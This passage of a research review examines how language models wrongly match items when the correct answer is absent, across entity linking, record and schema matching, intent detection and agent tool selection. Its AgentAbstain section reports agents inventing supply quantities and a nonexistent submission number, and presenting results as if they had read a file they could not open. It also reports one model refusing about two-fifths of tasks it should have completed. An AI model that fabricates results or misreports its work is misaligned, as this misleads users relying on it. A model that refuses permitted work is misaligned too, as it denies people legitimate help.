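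Yes/no questions also worked only in their intended format. When the researchers asked the same questions as choices between "true" and "false", Jev rejected all three wrong answers just 27% of the time.

### A possible hidden share for "uncertain"

Porcedda suggests that Jev's choice format leaves out a share for "uncertain", based on 365 short problems that give enough information to work out the exact probability of a statement. A problem might say that 800 of 1,000 objects are of one kind and ask about an object drawn at random. Porcedda asked Jev about each statement as a yes/no question, as a choice between "True" and "False", and as a rating on a ten-level scale from completely false to completely true.

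The yes/no probabilities were off by 0.08 on average and the ratings by 0.11, but the choice probabilities were off by 0.24. Porcedda then looked for a formula that would turn the ratings into the choice probabilities. Let *s* be the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula treats *s* as the probability of "true" and assigns part of the remainder to "uncertain":

*u* = *s*^0.53 × (1 − *s*)^1.01.

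It then removes *u* and rescales the rest, so the predicted probability of choosing "True" is *s* / (1 − *u*). For a rating of 0.40, *u* is 0.37, and 0.40 / 0.63 gives the 63% mentioned earlier. A statement that is probably false therefore appears probably true.

The formula explains about 83% of the variation in Jev's choice probabilities (*R*² = 0.834). Reversing it cuts their average error from 0.24 to 0.12. However, Porcedda inferred the formula from Jev's outputs alone and fitted its two exponents to the same problems used to test the correction. Other curves might fit equally well.

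Other results give reasons for doubt. Li and colleagues asked Jev separate yes/no questions about three labels, exactly one of which applied. If Jev were setting aside a share for "uncertain", we might expect the three probabilities to add up to less than 1, but on average they added up to 1.14. A tendency to say yes could hide such a share, so this doesn't rule out Porcedda's explanation. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's choice probabilities were off by only about 0.03 overall on 22 ordinary datasets, so the distortion may be specific to problems about probability.

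Even if the explanation is correct, the missing share would mean "I don't know" rather than "no match", because every statement in the test was either true or false.

### How much an explicit "none" option repairs

Adding a "none" option makes a correct answer possible, but how often the model chooses it depends heavily on the task. The table shows Jev's error rates with such an option. The results for entity types and for requests with five options come from *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026).

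| Task | Study | False match rate | False no-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policies | Zhong and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Random passages | Munot | 0% | not reported |
| A question's own passages | Munot | 16% | not reported |
| Type of entity, 13 options | *Benchmarking candidate coverage* | 18% | at most 3% |
| User requests, 150 options | Deußer and colleagues | 22% | about 1% |
| User requests, 5 similar options | *Benchmarking candidate coverage* | 36% | 3% |
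| Human rights articles | Munot | 63% | not reported |
| Sums | Zhong and colleagues | 93% | at most 1% |

Letting the model answer that nothing matches works well when the wrong entries are clearly irrelevant or the model can compare the item with each entry directly, but badly when the model first has to calculate something or make a fine judgement. Where the rates of missed matches and false matches are both known, Jev rarely missed a real match, so its remaining errors are mostly false matches, which hide gaps in the list.

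Other models can err in the opposite direction, by reporting no match when the list contains one. Laya, an open decision model in the same benchmark, had a false match rate of 14% on requests with five similar options, but a false no-match rate of 28%. When a search program supplied ten options instead, Laya rejected 49% of the lists that contained the right option.

Changing the name of the option made little difference for Jev. Zhong and colleagues tried "None", "Other" and "None of the above" on the sums, and Jev chose them correctly 7%, 9% and 6% of the time. They also used 20 other problems to set a threshold, and rejected the list whenever "None" had a probability of at least 0.03. This raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, while accuracy on lists that contained the answer fell only from 99% to 97%. Jev had often given "None" more probability when the answer was missing, but "None"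 was seldom its top choice.

Such a threshold may not work for another task. In the benchmark, when a threshold for Jev set on entity types was applied to the emotions expressed in short texts, it rejected 69% of the lists that contained the right answer. A threshold set on emotions never rejected anything, on any task. A new threshold set on 80 labelled pairs of lists from news articles, with and without the right topic, worked much better for news. It rejected 82.5% of the lists without the right topic and 3.3% of the lists with it.

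New labels help only if the probability of "none" differs enough between lists with and without a match. For emotions, where categories such as joy and love overlap, a threshold set on the task's own examples still caught only 25% of the cases where the correct answer was missing from the list.

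## Measured results on records, ontologies, database columns and user requests

Developers of systems that link names to database entries have long had to predict NIL, the case where a name has no entry. Sevgili and colleagues treat this as classification with a reject option and describe four common ways to do it:

- The system reports NIL when its search returns no candidates.
- It reports NIL when the best candidate scores below a threshold.
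- It ranks NIL as an extra entry among the real candidates and reports it if it comes first.
- A separate classifier considers the best candidate, its score and other evidence, and decides whether to accept it.

The empty-list method does not work if the search always returns the nearest entries, however poorly they match. The other three methods depend on how well the system can judge whether the best candidate is good enough.

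### Missing entries and phrases that name nothing

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two reasons a phrase can lack an entry. The journalist Peter Blackburn, from the earlier example, is a missing entity. In a sentence about the stages of Hindu life, "the householder" is an ordinary phrase that names no particular person or thing, although the candidates included a film and a novel called *The Householder*. Someone may want to add an entry for the journalist, but the phrase needs none. Similarly, in compliance checks, a sentence in a law that only defines a term needs no control, so listing it as a gap is a mistake.

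The mix of missing entities and ordinary phrases varies widely between collections. In a sample of unmatched names from the news collection, 73% were missing entities and 10% were ordinary phrases. In the collection that Zhu and colleagues built, 17% were missing entities and 83% were ordinary phrases. The system that wrongly matched 55% of the absent names in the news collection wrongly matched 11% of the absent items in the new one, after separate training. The kind of absent item may not be the only reason for the drop, since the new collection also had a larger share of absent items to learn from.

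A system that finds the right entry more often can also be worse at rejecting lists that don't contain it. On the news collection, a simpler system that processes the name and the entry separately linked 65% of present names correctly and wrongly matched 30% of absent ones. The system with the 55% false match rate, which reads the two together, linked 83% of present names correctly. Both used the same score threshold, so the second system may just give higher scores. Adding information about each entity's type, such as person or film, lowered the second system's false match rate to 41% and slightly raised its accuracy on present names, so it did more than make the system answer NIL more often.

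In *It's All About the Confidence*, Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026) used language models to link names in nineteenth- and twentieth-century texts. In one version, a single prompt asked the model to select a candidate or return nothing. In the other, the model first had to say whether any candidate was an exact match, and it received the selection prompt only if it answered yes. That prompt still allowed it to return nothing, so the extra question could only add NIL answers.

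The extra question improved results in all four languages for newspapers where 43% of the names had no entry. It worsened them in all three languages for commentaries on classical literature, where only 2% had no entry. Results were mixed for two collections where 26% and 29% had no entry. This pattern would fit the question mainly making the models answer NIL more often. Anyone adding such a question to a matching check therefore needs a rough idea of how many items have no match.

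### Record matching and what F1 leaves out

Santini and colleagues report only F1 scores, as do many researchers who study record matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person, company or product. F1 combines precision, the share of reported matches that are right, with recall, the share of real matches that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × right matches / (2 × right matches + false matches + missed matches).

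Correct rejections don't appear in this formula, so F1 can be high even if the system rejects almost nothing. In the earlier example of 200 requirements, the model made 154 correct matches and 24 false ones, and missed 6. Its F1 is 308/338, or 91%, although it wrongly assigned a control to 60% of the requirements that had none.

In *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025), a small language model called DeBERTa accepted every pair of Portuguese company records it was tested on, so its false match rate was 100%. Its F1 was still 95.87%. Accepting every pair gives this score if about 92% of the pairs really match. Microsoft's Copilot and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, scored only slightly higher, at just over 96%.

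Larger tests show that good models can reject false pairs. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. Banks use such data to check whether a customer is under sanctions. A search program removed the obviously different pairs before analysts judged the rest, so many of the false pairs are hard to reject. For instance, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are both called Khalid Mehmood, and only their identity numbers, fathers' names and addresses distinguish them.

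A yes/no question about a pair is like a candidate list with one entry, so the share of false pairs that a model accepts is its false match rate for a list of one. The published error counts give these rates:

| System | False match rate | False no-match rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | 62% | 0.6% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 49% | 0.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1.0% | 95.2% |
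| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13% | 0.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% | 98.95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8.0% | 95.5% |

The rule-based system OpenSanctions used in production over-matched on purpose, because its operators preferred having analysts review false matches to missing a real one. The best language models rejected nearly all the false pairs and still found about 99% of the real ones, which is strong evidence against the idea that language models are always biased towards reporting a match.

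Smith and colleagues describe the models' errors as mostly missed matches, caused by names in different scripts or small discrepancies in dates and identifiers. Their counts show this pattern only for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other six models wrongly accepted more pairs than they wrongly rejected, even though real matches outnumbered false pairs by more than three to one. The prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction to answer "same" unless the model found a contradiction.

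GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same F1, but GPT-5 Nano accepts 29% of false pairs and Claude Opus 4.5 accepts 3%. The F1 scores are inflated because a third of the pairs are matches that the database created automatically from other matches. If Claude Opus 4.5 got all of those right, it missed about 14% of the matches that analysts judged. The automatic pairs are all matches, so they don't affect the false match rates.

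Results depend heavily on how hard the false pairs are to tell from real matches. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) describes a test of a language model on 2,194 pairs of product records from two shops. The model found 90.2% of the matches with 99.9% precision, which implies about one false match among roughly 1,100 false pairs. A simple rule that counts shared words had 99.4% precision, so the false pairs were probably easy to reject.

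*Match, Compare, or Select?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used records from the same two shops but compared each product with the ten most similar products in the other catalogue. When asked about each pair separately, GPT-3.5 had a precision of only 29%. The closer distractors probably explain part of the gap, though GPT-3.5 is also an older model.

### More evidence about an entry can lower the bar

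A model's standard for a match can also shift when the entry includes more records. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models one to sixteen verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. Each record listed a name, city and postcode. In the false pairs, the new record came from a different company with a similar name.

Six open models had false match rates between 0.4% and 15.4% with one verified record, and between 17.7% and 37.6% with sixteen. In a smaller test, the rate rose by 24 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

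The models also found many more real matches. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 18% of them with one record and 88% with sixteen. Its ability to tell companies apart improved less: it scored a real match above a false one 72% of the time with one record and 80% with sixteen. Most of the change therefore came from a lower threshold for accepting a match. Showing the same record sixteen times didn't have this effect, which suggests that the variety of the records matters and not just their number. Each new record adds a city, a legal form or a word that an unrelated company might share.

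One wrong match can lead to more. When one of four records shown to Qwen3-32B belonged to a different company, the model accepted 65% of that company's other records, compared with 33% when all four were correct. This increase didn't appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with a full address was enough to identify the company.

Han and colleagues didn't test compliance checks, but a similar problem could arise if some controls come with many supporting documents and others with a single sentence.

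### Ontology matching

An ontology is a structured vocabulary that defines a field's concepts and how they relate. Matching two ontologies means finding pairs of concepts with the same meaning, and many concepts have no counterpart. In *OAEI-LLM-T*, Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran one matching system with ten language models from 2024 or earlier on seven collections of ontologies, and compared the results with reference lists compiled by experts.

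They sort the errors into mappings missing from the model's output, mappings missing from the reference, and incorrect mappings, where the model and the reference match a concept differently. Mappings missing from the reference are the closest to forced fits, because the model matched concepts that the experts left unmatched.

On the anatomy collection, the GPT, Claude and Qwen models left out reference mappings more often than they invented mappings. The Gemma and ChatGLM models did the opposite. Llama 3 tended to leave mappings out, but Llama 3.1 tended to invent them, so a new version of a model can change which error is more common.

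When a model chose the wrong counterpart, its choice was usually related to the right one. Often it was a narrower concept, such as "session chair" instead of "chair", or one that an expert could defend. Few of the wrong choices were plainly irrelevant. GPT-4o classified these errors, although it was also one of the ten models tested.

These results don't give a false match rate because Qiang and colleagues report the proportion of each error type but not how many unmatched concepts each model handled correctly. They also note that the reference lists contain mistakes, so some of the invented mappings may be right. The system searches for candidates before the model judges them, so the search may have caused some of the missing mappings.

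### Schema matching

Schema matching pairs the columns of one database with those of another. In *Schema Matching with Large Language Models*, Parciak, Vandevoort and colleagues (2024) matched hospital tables to a standard format for health data, using only the names and descriptions of the columns. Nine pairs of tables gave 1,839 possible column pairs, of which 49 were matches. The definition of a match was strict, requiring each value in one column to determine the value in the other. The model could answer yes, no or unknown.

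When GPT-4 compared one hospital column with all the columns of a standard table, it returned about 64 matches on average, and 28 were right. The 36 false matches are only 2% of the 1,790 pairs that don't match, but that is more than one for every three hospital columns checked. Comparing one standard column with all the hospital columns worked better, finding 38 of the 49 real matches with 46 false ones. Checking in both directions may therefore find matches that one direction misses.

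Parciak and colleagues also gave GPT-4 all the columns of both tables and asked for every match at once. It gave a yes or no for only 2.9% of the pairs and didn't mention most of the rest. They count the unmentioned pairs as unknown. A gap report that treats those pairs as "no match" would be recording answers the model didn't give.

A newer model did much better on an easier test. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, Steiner and Bizer (2026) had GPT-5.2 match columns about video games, companies and music to a target format, and let it report that a column had no match. It found all 67 correct pairs and made no errors, even for two tables whose columns had names like "Attribute_1". But the source tables contained only 66 columns, so nearly every column must have had a match, and the test barely measured how GPT-5.2 handles a column that has none.

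In the next step, GPT-5.2 mapped categories such as music genres to standard ones, which gave it more chances to report no match. The pipeline keeps the original value if no standard category is suitable, and about 8% of the values stayed unmapped. Steiner and Bizer inspected the mappings and found them meaningful, but they don't report how many of the unmapped values really had no suitable category.

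### Requests outside the list

Companies use language models to sort users' requests into categories, called intents, so that software can respond to each. A request that fits none of them is out of scope. Researchers usually report out-of-scope recall, the share of these requests that the model rejects. The false match rate is the share that the model wrongly assigns to an intent.

Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, tested seven models on six collections of real requests, each with 8 to 59 intents. The best, Mistral Large, had an average false match rate of 36%, compared with 40% for Claude 3 Haiku and 67% for Mistral 7B. Results varied widely between collections. Claude 3 Haiku rejected 123 of 128 out-of-scope requests in one shopping collection but only 2 of 56 in another, where the example requests in its prompt came from a different source.

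A controlled experiment helps explain such differences. The researchers wrote requests for 20 narrow intents, such as asking for laptops within a budget, and merged up to five of them to create broader ones. They then varied how broad the intents were and how many the list contained. For a model that only names an intent or rejects the request, their measure of detection is

1 − (false match rate + false no-match rate) / 2.

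A model can't improve its detection score by trading one kind of error for an equal amount of the other. Broader intents lowered this score substantially but had little effect on how often the models chose the right intent for in-scope requests. Longer lists lowered both measures, but detection fell more. They had much less effect on detection by a small classifier trained on the intents.

A broad intent may cause forced fits because almost any request on the subject seems to belong to it. A control as broad as "maintain appropriate security" could do the same in a compliance check.

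*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) reports that all the language models in the study detected out-of-scope requests better with a shorter list of intents. A shortlist can omit the right intent, so some developers train models on examples with the right intent removed from the list, as in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025).

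A long list doesn't always lead to poor detection, though. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), a Claude model rejected 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150, which has 150 intents, for a false match rate of about 14%. RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained on those intents, rejected 58.1%, for a false match rate of about 42%. The two models had similar accuracy on in-scope requests. But the published F1 scores imply that about 16% of Claude's rejections were wrong, compared with about 2% of RoBERTa's.

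### Which studies report a false match rate

| What the results show about absent items | Studies |
|---|---|
| The false match rate, or figures that give it directly | Zhu and colleagues; Smith and colleagues; Han and colleagues; *Beyond Traditional Algorithms*; Arora and colleagues; *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* |
| Precision and recall, from which a reader can estimate or limit it | *When Do LLMs Actually Help?*; Wang and colleagues |
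| F1 or other figures that conceal it | Santini and colleagues; Qiang and colleagues; Parciak and colleagues; Steiner and Bizer |

The rates in the first row are not all comparable, because those from Zhu and colleagues, Arora and colleagues and the CLINC150 test are for an item checked against a whole list, while the other three are for a single yes/no question. The counts from Parciak and colleagues also give a rate for pairs of columns, but not the share of unmatched columns that received a false match.

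### Does choosing from a list cause forced fits?

Some of the deletion experiments suggested that models pick the least wrong option on a list. If this is the main cause of forced fits, asking about each entry separately should produce fewer of them.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with GPT-3.5 on eight pairs of databases. For each pair, they took 100 records with a match and 100 without, and gave the model ten candidates for each record. With the selection method, the model chose one candidate or none. Parciak and colleagues made a similar comparison for columns. The numbers below are averages calculated from the published results.

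| Test | Method | Real matches found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, GPT-3.5 | Yes/no question for each pair | 78 of 100 | 115 |
| Records, GPT-3.5 | Selection from ten candidates | 87 of 100 | 66 |
| Columns, GPT-3.5 | Yes/no question for each pair | 10 of 49 | 12 |
| Columns, GPT-3.5 | One column against a whole table | 27 of 49 | 78 |

In the record test, selection produced forced fits for at least 53 of the 100 absent records on average. It gave an average of 66 false matches, and at most 13 of these could be wrong choices for records with a match, because the model chose correctly for the other 87.

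Yes/no questions produced even more false matches, but one record could have several, so the totals don't show how many absent records received a false match. The rates can be compared for two of the eight database pairs, and yes/no questions had the lower rate in both. On one pair of film databases, their false match rate was at most 6%, compared with at least 19% for selection. But they found 52 of the 100 real matches, while selection found 94. On one pair of citation databases, the false match rate was at most 66% for yes/no questions and at least 73% for selection.

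In the column test, asking a yes/no question about each pair of columns gave far fewer false matches but missed about 80% of the real ones. Parciak and colleagues conclude that a single pair doesn't give the model enough information. Munot's decision models also did worse when they couldn't compare the choices.

Separate questions have another disadvantage, which is that each one is a new chance to make a false match. If a model wrongly accepts a share *f* of false pairs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match on a list of *n* wrong entries is

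1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

At GPT-4o's rate of 4% on the sanctions data, the chance of at least one false match is 34% for ten entries and 87% for fifty. Real lists should usually give lower figures, because most entries are easier to reject than those pairs and the errors aren't independent. But in the test by Han and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's false match rate still rose from 6.8% when it saw one record of a company to 29.3% when the researchers asked about sixteen records separately and counted a yes to any of them as a match.

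The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that forced fits come mainly from asking models to select from a list. Yes/no judgements also produce many of them, especially with weaker models, similar distractors or long lists. Han and colleagues found that the model still accepted weaker matches for larger sets of records when it had to select one of two companies or "none", so that problem isn't specific to either format. A better test would give a recent model the same present and absent items in both formats and report both error rates for each.

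Combining the two methods may work best. A model could select the best entry from the list and then answer a yes/no question about that entry alone, so errors don't accumulate over many questions. *SINT-Flow* (2026) describes a column-matching system that works this way because a single false match can spoil a whole group of columns. Wang and colleagues considered such a check but argued that it would undermine the advantages of selection. They instead used yes/no questions to reduce ten candidates to four before selection, which raised F1 by about 8 percentage points, mainly by improving precision.

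Arora and colleagues tested a form of selection followed by verification with Mistral 7B. The model first had to choose an intent, with no option to reject the request. A program then compared the model's internal representation of the request with those of known examples of that intent, and rejected the request if the difference exceeded a threshold. On three collections, the false match rate fell from 54% to 29%, 62% to 22%, and 80% to 5%, but accuracy on in-scope requests also fell, from 84% to 77%, 86% to 74%, and 69% to 41%. A developer could choose a less strict threshold, accepting more false matches in return for fewer rejected requests.

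## Measured results on agents with no suitable tool or no possible answer

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions in other software that can look up a flight, send an email or transfer money. Each function has a name, a description and parameters for details such as a city or a date. Choosing a tool is another case of matching an item to a list, with the user's request as the item and the functions the agent can call as the list. Nothing on the list matches if no function would do what the user wants.

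A forced fit can do more damage in an agent than in a report, because software may act on it before anyone reviews it. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a refund when the agent's only tool transfers funds.

### How the standard benchmark scores irrelevant tools

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use, has a section on irrelevance detection, where no available function is relevant to the request. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that a model passes if it says why no function applies or replies without calling one, so the false match rate is 100% minus the model's score on this section. A separate section on relevance detection contains requests with at least one relevant function, so it can reveal models that score well on irrelevance by rarely calling anything.

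A model can pass the irrelevance test without reporting that no tool matches. In one example reproduced in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the tool provided calculates body mass index. A model that replies "25 square metres" passes without mentioning that the tool is unsuitable. A compliance check needs the model to say so explicitly.

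*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, April 2026) reported average irrelevance scores of 80.2% for leading models and 62.5% for open ones, so the average false match rates were about 20% and 37.5%.

Other models do much better on at least part of the test. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models trained on different collections of tool calls. The models wrongly called a function on 6, 11 and 17 of 240 irrelevance items, or between 2.5% and 7%. Each time, the function's name or parameters resembled the request. For instance, when asked about traffic laws in Texas, one model called a function named "lawsuit_search".

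*Hammer* (2024) reports that as small models got better at picking the right function during training, they got worse at noticing when none was suitable. The researchers responded by adding 7,500 training examples with the right function removed. *APIGen* (2024) describes two other ways to create examples with no suitable tool. A request for the weather on a particular date might come with a tool for a different purpose, such as finding house prices, or with a weather tool that lacks a necessary parameter, such as one that accepts a city but no date.

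*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model whose training data paired every request on a tool's topic with a call. The model learned to call tools that matched the topic but not the function. Adding near misses to the training data raised its irrelevance score from 75.0% to 89.6%, about its level before the training, but also made the model worse at asking for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools.

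Calling a tool when none is needed is a different mistake. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models access to tools and 250 questions they could answer without them. Seventeen models called a tool less than 2% of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B did so 78% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 98%. Soni's instructions told the models when to answer directly. Some models used tools much more often in Zeng and colleagues' test on easy arithmetic problems, where DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged about one call per problem. Still, most models in Soni's test could answer without calling a tool, so a general tendency to call tools probably doesn't explain most of the errors on irrelevant tools.

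### When the arguments fit but the tool does not

Liu, Lin and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, which they call structural alignment bias. Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the only tool checks for sales of Nintendo Switch games. The tool can't answer the question, but it has one slot for a game's title and another for a region, and the request supplies exactly one value for each. The researchers hypothesize that models treat this fit as a sign that the tool is suitable.

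Earlier tests usually paired requests with random tools, which fit neither the form nor the purpose of the request, so the tests couldn't separate the two kinds of fit. The researchers wrote 101 tool templates, made several versions of each for different services, and paired requests meant for one version with another version of the same tool. This gave 5,050 cases in which the tool had a slot for every detail in the request but served the wrong purpose, so any call was an error.

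The researchers tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models made a wrong call at most 0.16% of the time when offered random tools, but between 10.5% and 41.9% of the time when offered tools whose slots fitted. A developer who tested these models only with random tools would conclude that they almost never make forced fits.

To test whether the slots caused the errors, the researchers replaced one slot and left the request and the tool's name unchanged. In the PlayStation example, they replaced "region" with an option to include downloadable content. The tool was still unsuitable, but wrong calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and 83% for Watt-Tool-8B. Removing a slot or adding one that the request didn't fill also reduced wrong calls. So when these models reject a tool, they may do so because the details don't fit rather than because the tool has the wrong purpose.

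Adding more matching details had the opposite effect. The table shows results for templates set aside for testing, both in their basic form and with four more details in the request and four more slots to hold them. It also shows the effect of two remedies on the harder version.

| Model | Wrong calls, basic version | Wrong calls, four more details | With a prompt allowing refusal | With adjusted attention |
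|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 90% | 76% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 82% | 66% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41% | 91% | 66% | 21% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38% | 68% | 68% | 11% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 9% | 40% | 38% | 13% |

The prompt, which told the model to refuse if no suitable tool was available, helped the Qwen models somewhat and the other two hardly at all. The researchers' own remedy changes the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of a text influences the model's processing of the others. They identified attention links that encouraged a refusal when the purpose was wrong and others that encouraged a call when the details fitted, then strengthened the first kind and weakened the second. Across all versions of the test, this reduced wrong calls by about 46 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for the prompt.

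On a separate test of ordinary tool use, accuracy changed by at most four points, so the adjusted models hadn't simply stopped calling tools. That test may not show whether they had become too reluctant to call the right tool when it closely resembles a wrong one. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

These are small models, and the researchers turned reasoning off, so the rates may be much lower for the best current systems. But similar distractors also cause trouble for larger models. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) reports that when the right functions were available, most models did worse if the irrelevant functions added shared variables with the right ones than if they were unconnected. GPT-5 did better with unconnected functions added than with no extra functions.

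A compliance check could run into the same problem. A model might match a requirement to review suppliers' access to company systems every quarter with a control for reviewing employees' access every quarter. The action and frequency are the same, but the control covers the wrong people. Tests of a model for this kind of work should include requirements that no control meets, where the closest control matches most of the details but has a different purpose.

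### Agents that should stop before acting

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on longer tasks in simulated software environments. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. An agent should complete one task in each pair and decline the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and one that decides at random gets at most a quarter right on average.

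There are eight reasons to decline. The last column shows the share of pairs in which an agent handled both tasks correctly, averaged over the 17 models.

| Reason to decline | Example | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | The user wants a Slack message sent, but the agent only has email tools | 67% |
| Tool failure | A tool that the task depends on always returns an error | 56% |
| Risk found during the task | Files in a folder to be cleared are marked "do not delete" | 55% |
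| Missing detail | The user asks for a patient's record to be sent but doesn't name the patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| High stakes | The user asks the agent to post their salary details to the whole company | 36% |
| Conflicting constraints | The user wants a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |

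To count as abstaining, the agent has to refuse, flag the problem or ask for clarification in its final reply. If the task calls for an action that changes something, such as sending an email, the agent must also not have taken that action. An agent that stops without explanation fails. GPT-5.4, one of the 17 models tested, judged the replies. It agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 97% of the 277 replies they checked.

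Only the "insufficient tools" category closely resembles a list with no match. A failed tool is on the list but doesn't work, and an ambiguous request may have several matches. In the other categories, the agent could have every tool it needs and still have good reason to stop.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5% of all pairs right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, while the oldest model, GPT-4o, got 33.0%. But these overall scores are a poor guide to how agents handle missing tools. When the researchers removed a necessary tool from tasks that a model could complete with all the tools present, the model correctly declined 78% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined every time, GPT-5.5 78% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52% and GPT-5.1 46%. Each rate comes from at most 34 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. In some of the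 failures, the model may have stopped without saying why, rather than using an unsuitable tool.

This result is more encouraging than the one for tools with matching slots. The models are stronger, but the tasks may also be easier, because removing a necessary tool doesn't usually leave a near copy of it on the list, whereas Liu, Lin and colleagues always offered one.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe some of the failures. In a disaster-relief task, the agent had to confirm that supplies were available before requesting them, but the tool for confirming this was missing. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools, invented quantities, including 1,200 bottles of water, and reported a submission number that didn't exist. In a task about student financial aid, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o couldn't open the application they had been told to review, so they used other tools and presented the results as if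 they had read the application. In a third task, an agent told the user that its word-counting tool was missing but carried on with the later steps.

In the financial-aid case, the agent used a related tool in place of the missing one, which is the usual kind of forced fit. In the disaster-relief case, the agent made up the result without choosing any tool. Counting tool calls would therefore miss some cases in which an agent hides the lack of a suitable tool. It would also give full marks to an agent that stops without saying why, which happened in 17.8% of the tasks that agents should have declined across all eight categories.

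Newer models weren't always better at declining. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 87% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 82% for V3.2, but declined 43% of those it should have declined, down from 52%. The researchers calculate that it was about as good as V3.2 at telling the two kinds of task apart and was just more willing to act. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about as many tasks as Gemini 3 Flash but declined 65% of those it should have declined, compared with 44% for Flash, so it was better at telling them apart. All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Later ones may do better, but higher scores for completing tasks wouldn't be evidence of that.

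The researchers also tried adding instructions about restraint to the prompt. The stricter version told the agent to check that the request was clear and achievable with its tools, and never to substitute another tool for a required one. It had different effects on different models:

| Model | Failed to decline when it should have | Declined when it should have acted | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
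| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% → 25% | 5% → 12% | 40% → 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57% → 33% | 8% → 10% | 37% → 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% → 7% | 19% → 41% | 59% → 51% |

The instructions made the first two models much better overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and they made it refuse about two-fifths of the tasks it should have completed. The researchers wrote the stricter version with the eight categories in mind, so it may work less well on other problems. A milder sentence, which only gave the agent permission to ask or decline, also helped the first two models but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score. A prompt that stops one model from forcing a match can therefore make another report many gaps that don't exist.

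### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on unanswerable questions that don't involve tools. It combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. In one, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Abstaining includes expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing.

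Results ranged from nearly 100% on one dataset of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The average was almost the same for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether replies were abstentions, and it was right for 88% of those they checked by hand, so small differences aren't reliable.

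None of the benchmark's six categories is a list with the right entry missing, but two of them come close:

- Underspecified context means that the material supplied lacks something needed for an answer. Looking for a fact that isn't in a passage is similar to looking for a control that isn't in a catalogue.
- A false premise is a mistaken assumption in the question. "Which of these controls satisfies the requirement?" has one if none of them does.

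The other four categories have less in common with matching. They cover questions that have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or leave the user's intention unclear. A good reply might be "I don't know", a range of views or a request for clarification, but a compliance officer wouldn't learn from any of these that a control is missing. A model's overall score on AbstentionBench is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find gaps.

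Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were trained from. Abstention was 24% worse on average after the reasoning training, even on mathematics and science questions. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made its answers to ordinary questions more accurate but didn't improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse. The models often invented the missing information, and some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

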